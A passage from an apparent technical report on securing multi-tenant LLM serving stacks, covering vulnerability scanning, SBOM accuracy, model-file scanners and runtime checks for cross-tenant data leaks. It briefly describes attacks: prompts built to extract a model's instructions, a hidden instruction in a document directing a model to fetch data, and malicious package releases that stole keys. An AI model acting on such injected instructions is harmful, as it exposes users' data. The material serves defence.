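The 0.56 is the value for a serious loss of confidentiality with no other damage. In the second line, the first 0.85 means the attack works over a network, and the second means it needs no login. The 0.44 means success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and the 0.62 means another person has to do something, presumably send a request at the right moment.

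The same leak would score 7.5 if the attack were easy and required no action by another user. With the 0.44 multiplier for high attack complexity, a flaw that only exposes data cannot reach 7.0, whatever its other values are. Mix-ups between tenants often depend on timing, so they tend to score below the "high" range. INCIBE's score of 3.7 for the first redis-py CVE is another example.

Operators with many tenants can also treat any confidentiality flaw as urgent if the affected component handles several tenants' data. They would have to review more advisories, but a serving stack has only a few such components, mainly the cache client, gateway, retrieval store and engine.

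### NVD no longer analyses every CVE

For years, NVD staff at NIST, the US standards agency, tried to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE. NIST (2026) calls this work enrichment. CVE submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and NIST couldn't keep up, even though it enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has therefore concentrated on enriching three groups of CVEs. According to SecurityWeek, these are flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software that federal agencies use, and those in software that a US executive order defines as critical. NVD still lists other CVEs, but NIST doesn't schedule them for immediate enrichment. NIST moved its backlog of CVEs from before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted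 a CVE has already provided one. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE.

NVD published its record for the vLLM flaw on 13 August with neither a NIST score nor a product list. A scanner that depends on NVD's product lists can't match such a record to installed software. Scanners that use purls with OSV or GitHub's database are less affected, but they too now get fewer severity scores from a second source. A second score can matter, as Meta's and Snyk's scores for the same Llama Stack flaw differed by three points.

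### Flaws that a version check cannot match

A scanner misses a flaw when the component is not on its list, when no advisory exists for the flaw, or when the advisory does not cover the affected versions.

A scanner that matches package names and versions can miss vulnerable code copied from another project, such as the ShadowMQ code in SGLang. If a company builds vLLM from its own fork and renames the package, the scanner finds no match. If the company keeps the name and version but patches a flaw itself, the scanner still reports the flaw.

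A scan also misses a flaw until its advisory is published. Some advisories are late, as with vLLM's row-number flaw, and others are held back on purpose, as with LiteLLM's private fixes.

Wrong version ranges can make a scanner miss a real flaw or flag a safe version, as NVD's range for redis-py may do with the 4.3 series. Backports make ranges harder to write. If an advisory for LiteLLM's Host-header protection gave only the newest fixed version, 1.86.2, scanners would wrongly flag 1.85.2, which has the same protection.

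### Compiled libraries inside Python packages

Dependency lists leave out the compiled libraries that some Python packages carry inside their wheels, the ready-built archives that pip installs. Larson (2025), who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, calls these libraries "phantom dependencies", a term from Endor Labs. For example, versions up to 11.1.0 of Pillow, the image library that vLLM uses, include a copy of the FreeType font library with a known flaw. Updating FreeType through the operating system doesn't fix the flaw in Pillow, because Pillow uses its own copy.

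Some scanners search compiled files for signs of a library's name and version, but this produces many false alarms. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested four such tools on compiled files from Python packages. Only 26 to 33 per cent of the vulnerabilities the tools reported were real, and the tools found 49 to 88 per cent of the real ones.

The main cause of false alarms is that Linux distributions repair old versions of libraries without changing the main version number. If a wheel contains Red Hat's repaired copy of libxml2 2.9.1, a tool that recognises only "2.9.1" reports flaws that Red Hat has already fixed. For one flaw in PCRE2, a text-matching library, 61 of the 70 packages that included the library looked vulnerable by version number, but only two were vulnerable.

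The tool that Alexopoulos and colleagues built avoids this by identifying where each copy came from. Packaging tools alter a library's header when they put it in a wheel but leave its code unchanged, so the tool hashes the code and looks up the hash in a database of libraries from past Linux packages. If there is no match, it assumes that the package's maintainers built the library from source and calls the library's own functions to get its version. It identified 216 of 217 files and reported no false vulnerabilities.

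That comparison favours the new tool, because the team used the tool's own hash method to decide the correct answer for 188 of the 217 files. However, an exact code match is strong evidence, and the team checked the other 29 files by hand. Across all 1,878 packages with such libraries, the tool could identify 94.9 per cent of the library copies from projects that have ever had a CVE.

Many of the outdated copies come from old build systems. One common build image, manylinux2014, uses CentOS 7, which stopped receiving updates in June 2024. A maintainer who builds a new wheel with this image can include old, unpatched libraries without noticing.

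### Do SBOM tools agree?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, usually in CycloneDX or SPDX format. When a new advisory appears, an operator can search stored SBOMs for the affected package without scanning every server again, but only if the lists are accurate.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM generators on 3,287 GitHub repositories in October 2024 and repeated the test with newer versions a year later. For Python projects, average agreement between two tools on which packages a project contained was 10 per cent in the first test and 8 per cent in the second. After the year of updates, a generator's new list matched its old one for only 47 per cent of Python packages on average.

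The team also compared the tools' output with a reference list of dependencies for 100 Python projects.

| Generator | Projects with a valid SBOM | Listed packages that were correct | Reference packages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| gh-sbom | 36 | 73.8% | 58.5% |
| cdxgen | 98 | 29.8% | 43.0% |
| sbom-tool | 100 | 14.5% | 24.4% |
| ORT | 84 | 12.0% | 16.9% |
| Syft | 100 | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| ScanCode | 100 | None | None |

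The middle column of percentages may understate the tools' accuracy. The reference list mostly contains dependencies that are evident in a project, so a tool could be penalised for correctly listing a transitive one. The last column shows a clearer weakness, since even the best tool missed over 40 per cent of the packages on the list. That tool also worked for only 36 projects, because it depends on a GitHub feature that many repositories switch off.

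Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, got almost the opposite result. They gave Syft and Trivy lock files from projects in four languages, including 65 Python projects, and the two tools produced identical lists every time.

The difference comes mostly from the files the tools have to read. A requirements.txt file, the usual list of a Python project's direct dependencies, often gives a range of versions for a package or no version at all. For gym, a reinforcement-learning library from OpenAI, the file listed 15 packages, and both tools found only the five with exact versions. When Zhou and colleagues made a lock file for the same project, both tools found 32 packages. In the reference list that Wang and colleagues used, 74.4 per cent of the dependencies had no version.

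Zhou and colleagues report 100 per cent accuracy, but they took the correct answers from the same lock files. Their result therefore shows that the tools can read a lock file, not that the lock file matches what is on a server or covers bundled libraries. Creating lock files for existing Python projects is also difficult. The team's scripts managed it for only 42 of 220 projects, partly because they used only Poetry, which doesn't support every project's build system.

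An operator should therefore make one SBOM from the lock file and another from the finished image, and investigate any differences. bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth* (2026) recommends a similar routine for Python: lock files with hashes, a pip-audit scan on every build, and a CycloneDX SBOM for later searches. *Phantom Dependencies* (Larson, 2025) recommends pip-audit only for projects written purely in Python, which excludes most machine-learning stacks, and the scanner Grype for other projects. Any scanner should run without access to publishing tokens or production keys, because a malicious release of Trivy led to the first LiteLLM attack.

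### Scanners that skip components without warning

A scanner can also fail even with a correct SBOM. Rosso and colleagues tested seven scanners with 16 small SBOMs for which they knew the right result. All seven could find a vulnerable component from its purl, although Grype and dep-scan did so only when the version also appeared in a separate, optional field. Only Dependency-Track found one from its CPE.

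Most of the other tools gave no warning that they had skipped the CPE component. FOSSA, a commercial service, showed the component on screen, so a user could easily assume that FOSSA had checked it. Only Snyk's command-line tool listed each component it couldn't check. Some developers updated their tools after Rosso and colleagues reported these results, so the ranking may have changed.

Larson suggests checking for such failures by changing one package in a copy of an SBOM to a version with a known flaw, then scanning the copy. If no alert appears, the scanner isn't checking that kind of package. The test is worth repeating for each source of software, such as PyPI and the operating system, and after each scanner update.

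### PEP 770: an SBOM inside the package

*PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) proposed a way for Python packages to declare their bundled libraries. A package can carry SBOM files in its .dist-info/sboms folder, which pip installs with the rest of the package. A scanner that reads this folder can find Pillow's copy of FreeType, for instance, without guessing from the compiled file. Python's developers accepted the proposal in April 2025.

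In *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, Larson counted over 300 PyPI projects that already included such files. Red Hat and Fedora adopted the standard to reduce false alarms about Python packages that they patch themselves.

Much of the growth comes from auditwheel, the standard tool for copying libraries into wheels, which has been able to write these SBOMs since September 2025. It lists only libraries that come from operating-system packages and omits those that maintainers build from source. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that about half of the packages with bundled libraries don't use auditwheel, and wheels from before the change have no SBOM either. An incomplete SBOM can mislead more than a missing one because a scanner may treat it as complete.

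### False alarms, VEX and reachability

Zhou and colleagues scanned 16 repositories with Grype and Trivy and checked every alert by hand. Of 113 alerts, 104 (92 per cent) were false, mostly because the project never used the vulnerable part of the library. A Ruby project, for example, got ten alerts about web attacks in a large library from which it used only a few unrelated functions. The four Python projects had 28 alerts, of which four were real.

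The percentage may not hold for a serving stack, because the sample is small, the team chose projects with a typical number of alerts, and an inference engine uses its main libraries heavily. But even a much lower rate would be a problem for an operator with hundreds of packages, because people who see mostly false alarms start to ignore alerts.

One remedy is the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a format for stating whether a known flaw affects a particular product. An operator who keeps vLLM's default batch limits could reasonably mark CVE-2026-73558 as "not affected" for a chat service, because its batches are too small to trigger the fault. The scanner would then hide the alert. The statement would become false if someone later raised those limits to process long documents, so it should include the setting it depends on.

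Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX only records a conclusion, and somebody still has to do the analysis. Scanner support is also weak. In tests by Rosso and colleagues, only Dependency-Track hid an alert based on a VEX statement, and it needed a manual command to do so.

Reachability analysis traces which functions a program calls, directly or through its dependencies, and automatically drops alerts about functions the program can't reach. A check of this kind reduced Zhou and colleagues' 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine real ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues found 3,831 packages that required a vulnerable version of another package, and tracing calls narrowed these to 312.

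The method works only if the faulty function is known. Go's vulnerability database lists these functions in machine-readable form, and an automated check for Go cut 121 alerts to 31. Python advisories usually mention the function only in their text, if at all. Python programs can also choose which functions to call while they run, so an analysis of the code may miss a real path or include an impossible one.

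A reachable function isn't always dangerous, either. vLLM's faulty function runs inside every layer of many models, so a call trace would keep the alert even for an operator whose batches are always small. A trace could also miss a serious threat, such as the startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8, which no program had to call. Reachability analysis is useful for accidental flaws, but operators should never use it to dismiss a report of a malicious package.

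### Scanners for model files

Model files that use pickle can also run code when loaded. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based model files in 9.3 per cent of them. Safetensors, a data-only format, avoids this risk.

Ordinary vulnerability scanners don't detect dangerous instructions in a file, so operators need a separate tool to check for them before anyone loads it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing tools and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

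| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a tool couldn't scan. ModelScan's 8.4 per cent is seven missed files, so it must have scanned 83 of the 92 malicious ones. If the nine unscanned files also count as misses, it missed 16, or 17 per cent. Fickling flagged nearly every malicious file, but it also flagged almost every harmless one.

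DITTO reconstructs what a file would do and uses a language model to judge whether that looks like normal loading. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the other scanners. It was tested on a benchmark that its own developers assembled, so it may detect other attacks less reliably.

PickleScan did less well in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), where it missed 5 of 84 malicious files and ModelScan missed 9. Both tools flagged only 16 of 252 harmless files. Qin and colleagues seem to have counted PickleScan's warnings about unknown functions as alarms, which would explain why it caught more malicious files in their test and flagged more harmless ones. An operator who ignores those warnings will probably miss some malicious files. At least one of the missed files was probably harmless, since Qin and colleagues found it was mislabeled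 and removed it from their malicious set.

A clean label can also mean that no tool scanned the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two harmful files in the Skops format. None of Hugging Face's scanners supported the format, and the site labelled both files "Safe".

### Five cases

The table applies an ordinary version-matching scanner to flaws and attacks from earlier sections.

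| Case | On the component list? | Matching advisory? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| redis-py before 26 March 2023 | Yes | No | Missed |
| ShadowMQ code that SGLang copied from vLLM | Only as SGLang | Only for vLLM | Missed |
| CVE-2026-73558 in vLLM | Yes | Yes, from 13 August 2026 | Found if a record names the PyPI package, but rated medium |
| FreeType inside Pillow 11.1.0 | Usually not | Yes, for FreeType | Missed unless the scanner examines compiled files or an SBOM lists the copy |
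| LiteLLM 1.107.0 in its first hours | Yes | No | Missed |

Better component lists would solve only the FreeType case. A tool that compares source code might have recognised vLLM's code inside SGLang, but somebody would still have had to check whether the copy was vulnerable. For redis-py and LiteLLM, the component list was already correct, but the advisory was missing.

Scanning is still useful after somebody identifies a malicious release, because the operator can search for every system that installed it. That search has to include old SBOMs and build logs, because a server that installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 on the morning of 21 October and moved to a safe version that evening looks clean in a new scan, even though the malware had hours to copy the server's keys.

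## Which checks on a running service reveal cross-tenant access?

A vulnerability scanner compares version numbers, so it can't detect that Ben has just received Ana's account page. To catch that, the operator has to check the data itself while the service is running. Eight methods for doing this follow. None of them seems to have a published detection rate for cross-tenant leaks, so their strengths must mostly be inferred from how they work.

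The most detailed list of things to monitor is in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 24 February 2026), a position paper that covers 14 kinds of threat and lists the records an operator should collect for each. For cross-tenant leaks, which it calls "cross-context disclosure", the suggested warning signs include cached data sent to the wrong tenant, planted strings appearing in someone else's output, and unusual patterns in GPU memory.

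Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates for these proposals. Their paper also excludes vulnerabilities "rooted in traditional software engineering", although two of its examples are a badly designed cache key and a faulty memory allocator. At least one proposal would not work well with vLLM. The paper recommends logging when the GPU allocates and frees memory, but vLLM reserves one pool of cache blocks and reuses them itself, so such a log would not show a block passing from one tenant to another.

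### Ownership checks on every cache read

An ownership check compares the tenant who asked for a record with the owner named inside the record. The service writes the owner into each record when it stores it, and then reads records like this:

```
function read_record(tenant, key):
    record = cache.get(key)
    if record is empty:
        return database.get(tenant, key)
    if record.owner != tenant:
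        send_alert(tenant, record.owner, key)
        cache.close_connection()
        return database.get(tenant, key)
    return record.data
```

The record has to include its owner's name because a correct request can still return another tenant's data, as happened in the ChatGPT leak. A reply with no owner, such as a stray "PONG", should count as a mismatch. The alert contains identifiers but not the record's contents, which would expose one tenant's data to everyone who reads the alerts.

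A check for cross-tenant access needs to get the tenant's identity from somewhere other than the cache, such as a signed login token. Wyze's *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* says that about 13,000 users of its home security cameras received thumbnail images from other people's cameras in February 2024, and that 1,504 of them tapped on the images. Wyze blamed a third-party caching library that had mixed up users and devices when many cameras came back online at once. A check that looked up the camera's owner in the same cache could have got the wrong owner and let the image through. Silicon Republic reports that Wyze added a verification step before users could open videos and temporarily made its device-ownership checks bypass the cache. OpenAI had added ownership checks to its Redis reads in 2023.

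These checks catch connection mix-ups and bad cache keys. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two users ask "What is my recent project status?" and the service builds the cache key from the question alone. The second user gets the first user's answer unless the service compares the cached answer's owner with the user asking.

The check fails if the label is wrong. If a mix-up puts Ana's details into a page that the server then stores as Ben's, every later read of that page will pass. The check also misses leaks between two employees of the same company if the company counts as one tenant, and it doesn't stop a thief who logs in with Ana's password. The comparison takes almost no time. Most of the programming effort goes into finding every place where the service reads shared data and labelling the records that all tenants may see.

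### Why an ownership check misses a swap in a GPU batch

The rows of a GPU batch don't record an owner, so a check can't compare owners there. In vLLM's row-number fault, the server misread data but still put the results in the right rows, so the answer to Ben's request came back under Ben's request number even if part of it came from Ana's text. When the server later labels that answer "Ben" and compares the label with Ben's login, the check passes.

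Labeling each row with its owner would help only if every GPU routine read the label from the same address as the data and checked it. A routine that looked up the label separately by row number would still get "Ben".

### Encryption that binds a record to its tenant

With this method, the sign of a leak is a failed decryption. The service derives a separate key for each tenant t,

K_t = KDF(master secret, t),

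where KDF is a function that turns one secret into many unrelated keys. It encrypts each record with the owner's key and adds a short tag that only the same key can verify. When someone requests a record, the service derives the requesting tenant's key. If Ben's request brings back Ana's record, the tag doesn't match and the service gets an error instead of Ana's data. With a 128-bit tag, a wrong key would pass by accident about once in 10³⁸ attempts.

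This method catches the same mix-ups as an ownership check, and it still protects the data if a programmer forgets to compare the owners. A stolen copy of the database is also unreadable without the master secret. The method fails if the server misidentifies who is asking, because it then derives the wrong tenant's key. It also can't reveal a GPU swap, since the service has to decrypt the text before the model can use it.

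A similar safeguard caused some LiteLLM users' requests to fail in February 2026. OpenAI's Responses API can return a model's intermediate reasoning as encrypted items that only the organisation that created them can use. LiteLLM spread requests over several deployments with different API keys, so a follow-up request could reach another organisation's deployment and fail with an organisation-mismatch error. If a router chooses evenly among N deployments, it picks a wrong one with probability 1 − 1/N (50 per cent for two deployments, 75 per cent for four). LiteLLM describes the errors as failed decryptions, but their wording suggests that the provider also compared organisation identifiers.

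The safeguard correctly refused the items, but the same customer held all the keys, so no data was at risk. Each error was a false alarm that broke a valid request. LiteLLM fixed this by recording the original deployment in each item and sending follow-ups back there. It extended the fix on 3 March because streamed responses still lacked this information. The main burden of this kind of encryption is therefore managing keys and routing requests, rather than computing time. The encryption also prevents tenants from sharing stored data.

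### Request identifiers in replies

A client can detect a misplaced reply if it attaches a unique number to each request and the server copies that number into the reply. The client compares the two before it passes on any data. If they differ, it discards the reply, closes the connection and sends an alert.

An ordinary Redis reply has no such number, but a client can do a similar check with Redis's ECHO command, which returns whatever text the client sends. Suppose the client requests Ben's record and immediately sends "ECHO 8147". If the connection's replies no longer match its requests, the second reply won't be 8147, and the client can discard both. The failed ping in drago-balto's script exposed the redis-py fault in much the same way.

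This method catches replies that arrive out of order, even when they have the expected type. It doesn't catch a bad cache key, because Redis then correctly returns the record the client requested. It also misses GPU swaps, where the engine returns the wrong content under the right number.

The number has to pass through the component that might be at fault. If a gateway copies it straight from the incoming request to its own response, a match proves nothing about the connections behind the gateway. Using ECHO doubles the number of commands, but the two commands travel together, so the client hardly waits any longer.

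### Planted markers in test tenants

A planted marker is a unique string in a test tenant's data. The operator puts a different random string in each test account and uses the accounts regularly so that their data passes through the same caches as everyone else's. A program then searches for each string in the responses sent to every other tenant. It also compares each test account's responses with the expected ones, in case they contain a customer's data.

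Suppose a service handles a billion reads a day, one read in a million returns another account's record, and 0.1 per cent of accounts are planted. That makes 1,000 swaps a day. Each swap involves two accounts, one whose data goes astray and one that receives it. The chance that at least one of them is planted is

1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002,

so about two swaps a day involve a planted account. The chance of at least one in a day is

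1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86, or 86 per cent.

The calculation assumes that:

- planted accounts are as active as the average account, which takes about a million artificial reads a day
- swaps affect accounts at random and independently of one another
- every swapped record contains the marker or other text that the operator can recognise
- the operator checks every response.

Changing the assumptions can make a large difference.

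| Change to the example | Expected swaps involving a planted account | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No change, one day | 2 | 86% |
| The operator searches only customers' responses | 1 | 63% |
| The fault lasts nine hours, as OpenAI's main exposure did | 0.75 | 53% |
| The service has only a million reads a day | 0.002 | 0.2% |

Swaps caused by the redis-py fault would also not be independent. A planted account on a connection that is one reply behind is involved in two swaps in a row, once as the receiver and once as the owner. The expected number of swaps stays at two a day, but they come in pairs, so the chance of at least one in a day falls to about 63 per cent.

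Markers are less reliable once the data has passed through a model. Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source security tools, place a "canary word" in a model's instructions and look for it in the answer. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested such tools with 11,000 prompts designed to make a model reveal its instructions and 1,000 ordinary prompts. They concluded that the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff were not effective. They tested attacks on a single application, not leaks between tenants, but the result points to a general weakness, since a model can reveal the substance of a text without repeating a random string from it. An operator can partly avoid this by also searching the text that goes into the model, such as retrieved documents, and by using markers that an answer would naturally include, such as the name of an invented project.

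A random marker causes few false alarms, although an engineer who copies test data into a support ticket may trigger one. The main drawbacks are the artificial traffic and the need to search every response and exclude the test accounts from bills and statistics.

### Comparing access logs with ownership records

An operator can also look for leaks afterwards. The service logs the time, the tenant and the identifier of each record it returns. A separate program then looks up who owned each record at that time and lists every case where the tenant had no right to it. Zhang and colleagues propose this for retrieval stores, with a log that links each user and query to the documents returned.

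The log must record what the service returned as well as what it requested. In the redis-py fault, a log of requests alone would have shown Ben asking for his own record, which looks normal even if the service returned someone else's.

This comparison can catch connection mix-ups, bad cache keys and missing filters in a retrieval store. It can also catch an attack described in *Systematization of Knowledge*, in which a tenant writes a query that the search engine will place close to another tenant's private document. It doesn't detect GPU swaps. Someone using a stolen login looks like the rightful owner, although the volume or breadth of their queries may still stand out.

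Unlike the other methods, it can show who was affected. Wyze told individual customers that their thumbnails had appeared in another account but that nobody had tapped on them, which presumably required records of both events.

The drawbacks are delay and storage. At 100 bytes per entry, a billion reads a day produce 100 gigabytes of logs. Keeping a random 1 per cent reduces this to one gigabyte and still captures about ten of the 1,000 daily swaps in the example above. That is enough to discover the fault but not to identify everyone affected.

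### Tracking data as it moves through the service

Data-flow tracking attaches a tenant label to data when it enters the service and keeps the label on everything made from that data. If a program combines two pieces of data a and b, the result gets both sets of labels:

L(result) = L(a) ∪ L(b).

Before the service sends a response to tenant t, it checks that the labels include only t and "public".

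Tracking labels can catch mistakes that happen between reads. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails halfway through a task and restarts on another server, where temporary memory still holds text from someone else's session. If that text has kept its label, the final check will find it. Tracking could also catch a server storing Ana's details in a page labelled as Ben's, because the details would still carry Ana's label.

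Labels are easily lost when data moves from Python into a cache, a compiled library or the GPU, so the service has to save and restore them at each step. Labelling the language model's answers is especially hard. If the service gives each answer only the labels of its own request, it misses a GPU swap, but if it uses the labels of the whole batch, it flags every answer in a batch with more than one tenant.

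Tracking every value this way requires changes throughout the code and slows the program down. Labeling only large items, such as documents and conversation histories, requires fewer changes and slows it less. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for an agent's memory, in which each response would list the memory entries used to produce it.

### Alerts on cancellations and type errors

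Some faults cause visible errors before anybody notices a leak. For each server, the operator counts cancelled requests, replies of an unexpected type and failed pings, and sets an alert to fire when any count rises well above normal. If an alert fires, closing the affected connections is a sensible precaution while someone investigates.

Two signs could have triggered such an alert during the ChatGPT leak. Cancellations rose sharply when it began, and most of the mixed-up replies ended in errors. Heavy load can also be a warning sign, as Wyze's library failed under a surge in traffic.

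These alerts don't prove that a leak has happened. In February 2026, a change to LiteLLM's cache clean-up closed connections that were still in use, and requests to model providers failed with connection errors. LiteLLM took about six days to fix the fault and reported no leak, but an alert on errors could have gone off just as it would for a privacy breach.

Many leaks also produce no error. A leftover reply of the right type looks normal, and according to OSV, vLLM's flaw involving uncleared GPU memory produced "No error or warning". Operators should therefore monitor figures that can change while requests still succeed, including the share of requests that find a match in the cache. In July 2026, a LiteLLM fault reduced that share from about 90 per cent to between 25 and 45 per cent for some customers, and daily spending rose two- to threefold, although every answer was correct. An unexpected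 rise in the share would be more worrying for privacy, because it could mean that a change has accidentally removed the tenant from the cache key and tenants are now sharing entries.

These alerts are cheap because most services already collect the figures. The cost is mainly in the time people spend on false alarms.

### Monitoring outbound traffic

To detect stolen credentials, an operator can watch which outside addresses the servers contact and how much data they send. The operator first lists the addresses a server needs, such as those of its model providers, then sets the network to block, or at least report, connections to any others. Zhang and colleagues also suggest looking for large transfers shortly after someone opens sensitive files.

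Checking outgoing connections against a list of exact allowed addresses would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, which sent stolen data to models.litellm.cloud. A rule that allowed any address containing "litellm" would have missed them. The October malware first looked up its server's address in a file on GitHub, a site many companies allow, but its later connection to that server would have stood out.

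This method can't detect an ordinary cross-tenant leak, because the data leaves in a normal response to a genuine customer. It also can't show what a thief does on another computer with a stolen key. To detect that, the operator has to check the providers' usage records or leave on the server a decoy key that no program needs. Malware that copies every key will take the decoy too, and any attempt to use it reveals the theft.

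The address list needs regular updating, especially for AI agents that browse the web and so have no fixed destinations.

### Methods against faults

The table shows which faults each method can reveal. Its entries are conclusions from how the methods work, not test results.

| Method | Connection mix-up | Bad cache key | GPU row swap | Stolen credentials | Timing leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
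| Ownership check | Yes | Yes, if entries have owners | No | No | No |
| Tenant-bound encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Request identifier in reply | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Planted markers | By chance | By chance | Rarely | Only with decoy keys | No |
| Access logs against ownership | Yes, if they record what came back | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Data-flow tracking | If labels stay with the data | If labels stay with the data | No | No | No |
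| Error alerts | Often | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Outbound traffic | No | No | No | Yes, during the theft | No |

For most operators, ownership checks are the best place to start, since they add little overhead and stop the data before it reaches the wrong person. Access logs are a useful second step because they can reveal reads that the checks missed. The "bad cache key" column applies mainly to caches in the application. vLLM's prefix cache doesn't record an owner for each block, so an ownership check can't work on it.

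The columns for GPU swaps and timing leaks are almost empty. Two other techniques may help in these cases, and both have at least some test results.

### Replaying answers to find GPU faults

An operator can look for calculation errors by running a sample of requests again on a trusted copy of the model. The difficulty is that correct answers also vary because of rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reduce this problem by giving both copies the same random seed. The trusted copy reads the prompt and the finished answer together, and calculates which token it would have chosen at each position. The score for a token is

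δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*]),

where t* is the token the service returned, t̂ is the one the trusted copy prefers, ℓ is the model's score for a token, T is the temperature setting, and g is random noise from the shared seed. If the two copies agree, δ is zero. Over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the service was working properly.

Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model compressed to 4 bits after 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. They also simulated a bug that chose 1 per cent of tokens at random from the model's top 2 or top 32 candidates. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method detected both versions from modest samples. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average of the scores couldn't distinguish the top-2 bug from harmless differences between GPU types, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps could.

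They did not test a row swap. The method might well detect one, because an answer based partly on someone else's text should produce large gaps, but only if the operator happens to replay an affected request. Replaying 1 per cent of requests would cover about 1 per cent of the affected ones. The replay should also use small batches, because a batch as large as the original could trigger the same fault.

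A second method from the same work would suit models that return vectors, like the one in the row-number report, better. The service saves a small fingerprint with each answer, which is a compressed copy of the model's internal numbers, and the operator later replays the prompt and compares the results. Replaying takes less computing time than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once, but the operator has to keep customers' prompts until the replay is done.

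### Testing for a timing leak

A timing leak doesn't send anybody the wrong data, so there is no record to check. An operator can instead test whether the leak is possible. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) describes a statistical test with two accounts that should not share a cache. One account sends a prompt, and the other then sends the same prompt and measures the time to the first token. The second account also measures the time for random prompts that can't be in the cache. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of times using the largest gap between their distributions,

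D = max |F_same(t) − F_random(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within time t. A gap too large to be a coincidence suggests that the accounts share a cache. In more than half of the services tested, the customer could even read timings measured on the server itself, often from undocumented fields in the response.

An operator can run this test after each upgrade with a few hundred short requests. It shows whether a tenant could learn something from the cache, but not whether any tenant has. To detect an actual attacker, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for clients that send many slightly different requests. That may catch someone trying to reconstruct a long text, but not someone who checks for one account number with a single request.

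### Credentials in the monitoring data

Monitoring creates more copies of sensitive data, and those copies can leak too. For example, on 18 March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a fault that put API keys in its gateway's logs. It said the fault affected operators with a custom guardrail that returned the whole request instead of just a verdict. The gateway kept the request's headers in that data for internal use and failed to remove them before logging the guardrail's result, so the keys could appear in spending logs and in OpenTelemetry traces, which are detailed records of each request.

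LiteLLM noted that the fault did not let callers bypass the login or reach other tenants directly, although anyone who found a leaked virtual key could still use it. The company listed the duration as "unknown" and advised operators to replace any keys that might have appeared in the logs, restrict log access, and upgrade to version 1.82.3 or later. Six days later, that range also included the malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

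The monitoring company Braintrust had a similar problem. *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* explains that Braintrust's tracing code for LiteLLM could save the keys for model providers. The corrected version records only fields known to be safe. This is more reliable than removing known secrets, because LiteLLM accepts custom fields with any name. Braintrust warns that its search for exposed keys may miss some for the same reason.

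Shared logs also remained a weak point in a test of a system designed to isolate tenants. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each department its own model instance and data store, and reports that it withstood 92 per cent of 55 attack tests. The paper names misconfigured credentials and monitoring systems as the remaining risks. The 92 per cent measures how often the design prevented a leak, not how often anyone would have noticed one.

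Removing secrets from logs can introduce new faults. In August 2026, LiteLLM began to mask credentials in its records of failed model calls. A mistake in how the code copied those records made them roughly double in size with every retry. At one customer, where Redis was also unreachable, a single process grew to 61 gigabytes, and the gateway repeatedly ran out of memory.

Zhang and colleagues' position paper suggests measuring the share of sensitive fields that a service masks before storing them, and treating any fall as urgent. An operator can test the masking by sending requests with a fake API key in the header, including one request that triggers the guardrails, and then searching every log and trace for the key.

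## How can an operator tell a fault in third-party code from something the model did?

Suppose Ben complains that his company's chat assistant gave him an answer containing a stranger's name and order number. A cache or an inference engine may have mixed up two customers, or the model may have made up the details. The operator has at least seven explanations to consider.

| Explanation | What happened |
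|---|---|
| Invented text | The model wrote a plausible name and number, which may match a real person by chance |
| Memorised text | The model repeated something from its training data |
| Wrong permissions | The retrieval store returned a document that Ben isn't allowed to read |
| Hidden instruction | Text in a document or email told the model to fetch or show the data |
| Wrong cache entry | A cache returned another tenant's record or finished answer |
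| Swap in the engine | The inference engine read another request's data |
| Account takeover | Somebody else has been using Ben's account |

The operator should first find out where on the screen the data appeared. In March 2023, ChatGPT users saw strangers' chat titles and payment details on ordinary web pages. The model hadn't written those pages, so it couldn't have invented or memorised what was on them.

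### A suspected leak in January 2024

A ChatGPT user named Chase Whiteside found conversations in his chat history that he hadn't written. They included usernames and passwords from a pharmacy's support system and details of an unpublished research proposal. It looked like a repeat of the 2023 leak, and the first news story reported it as one.

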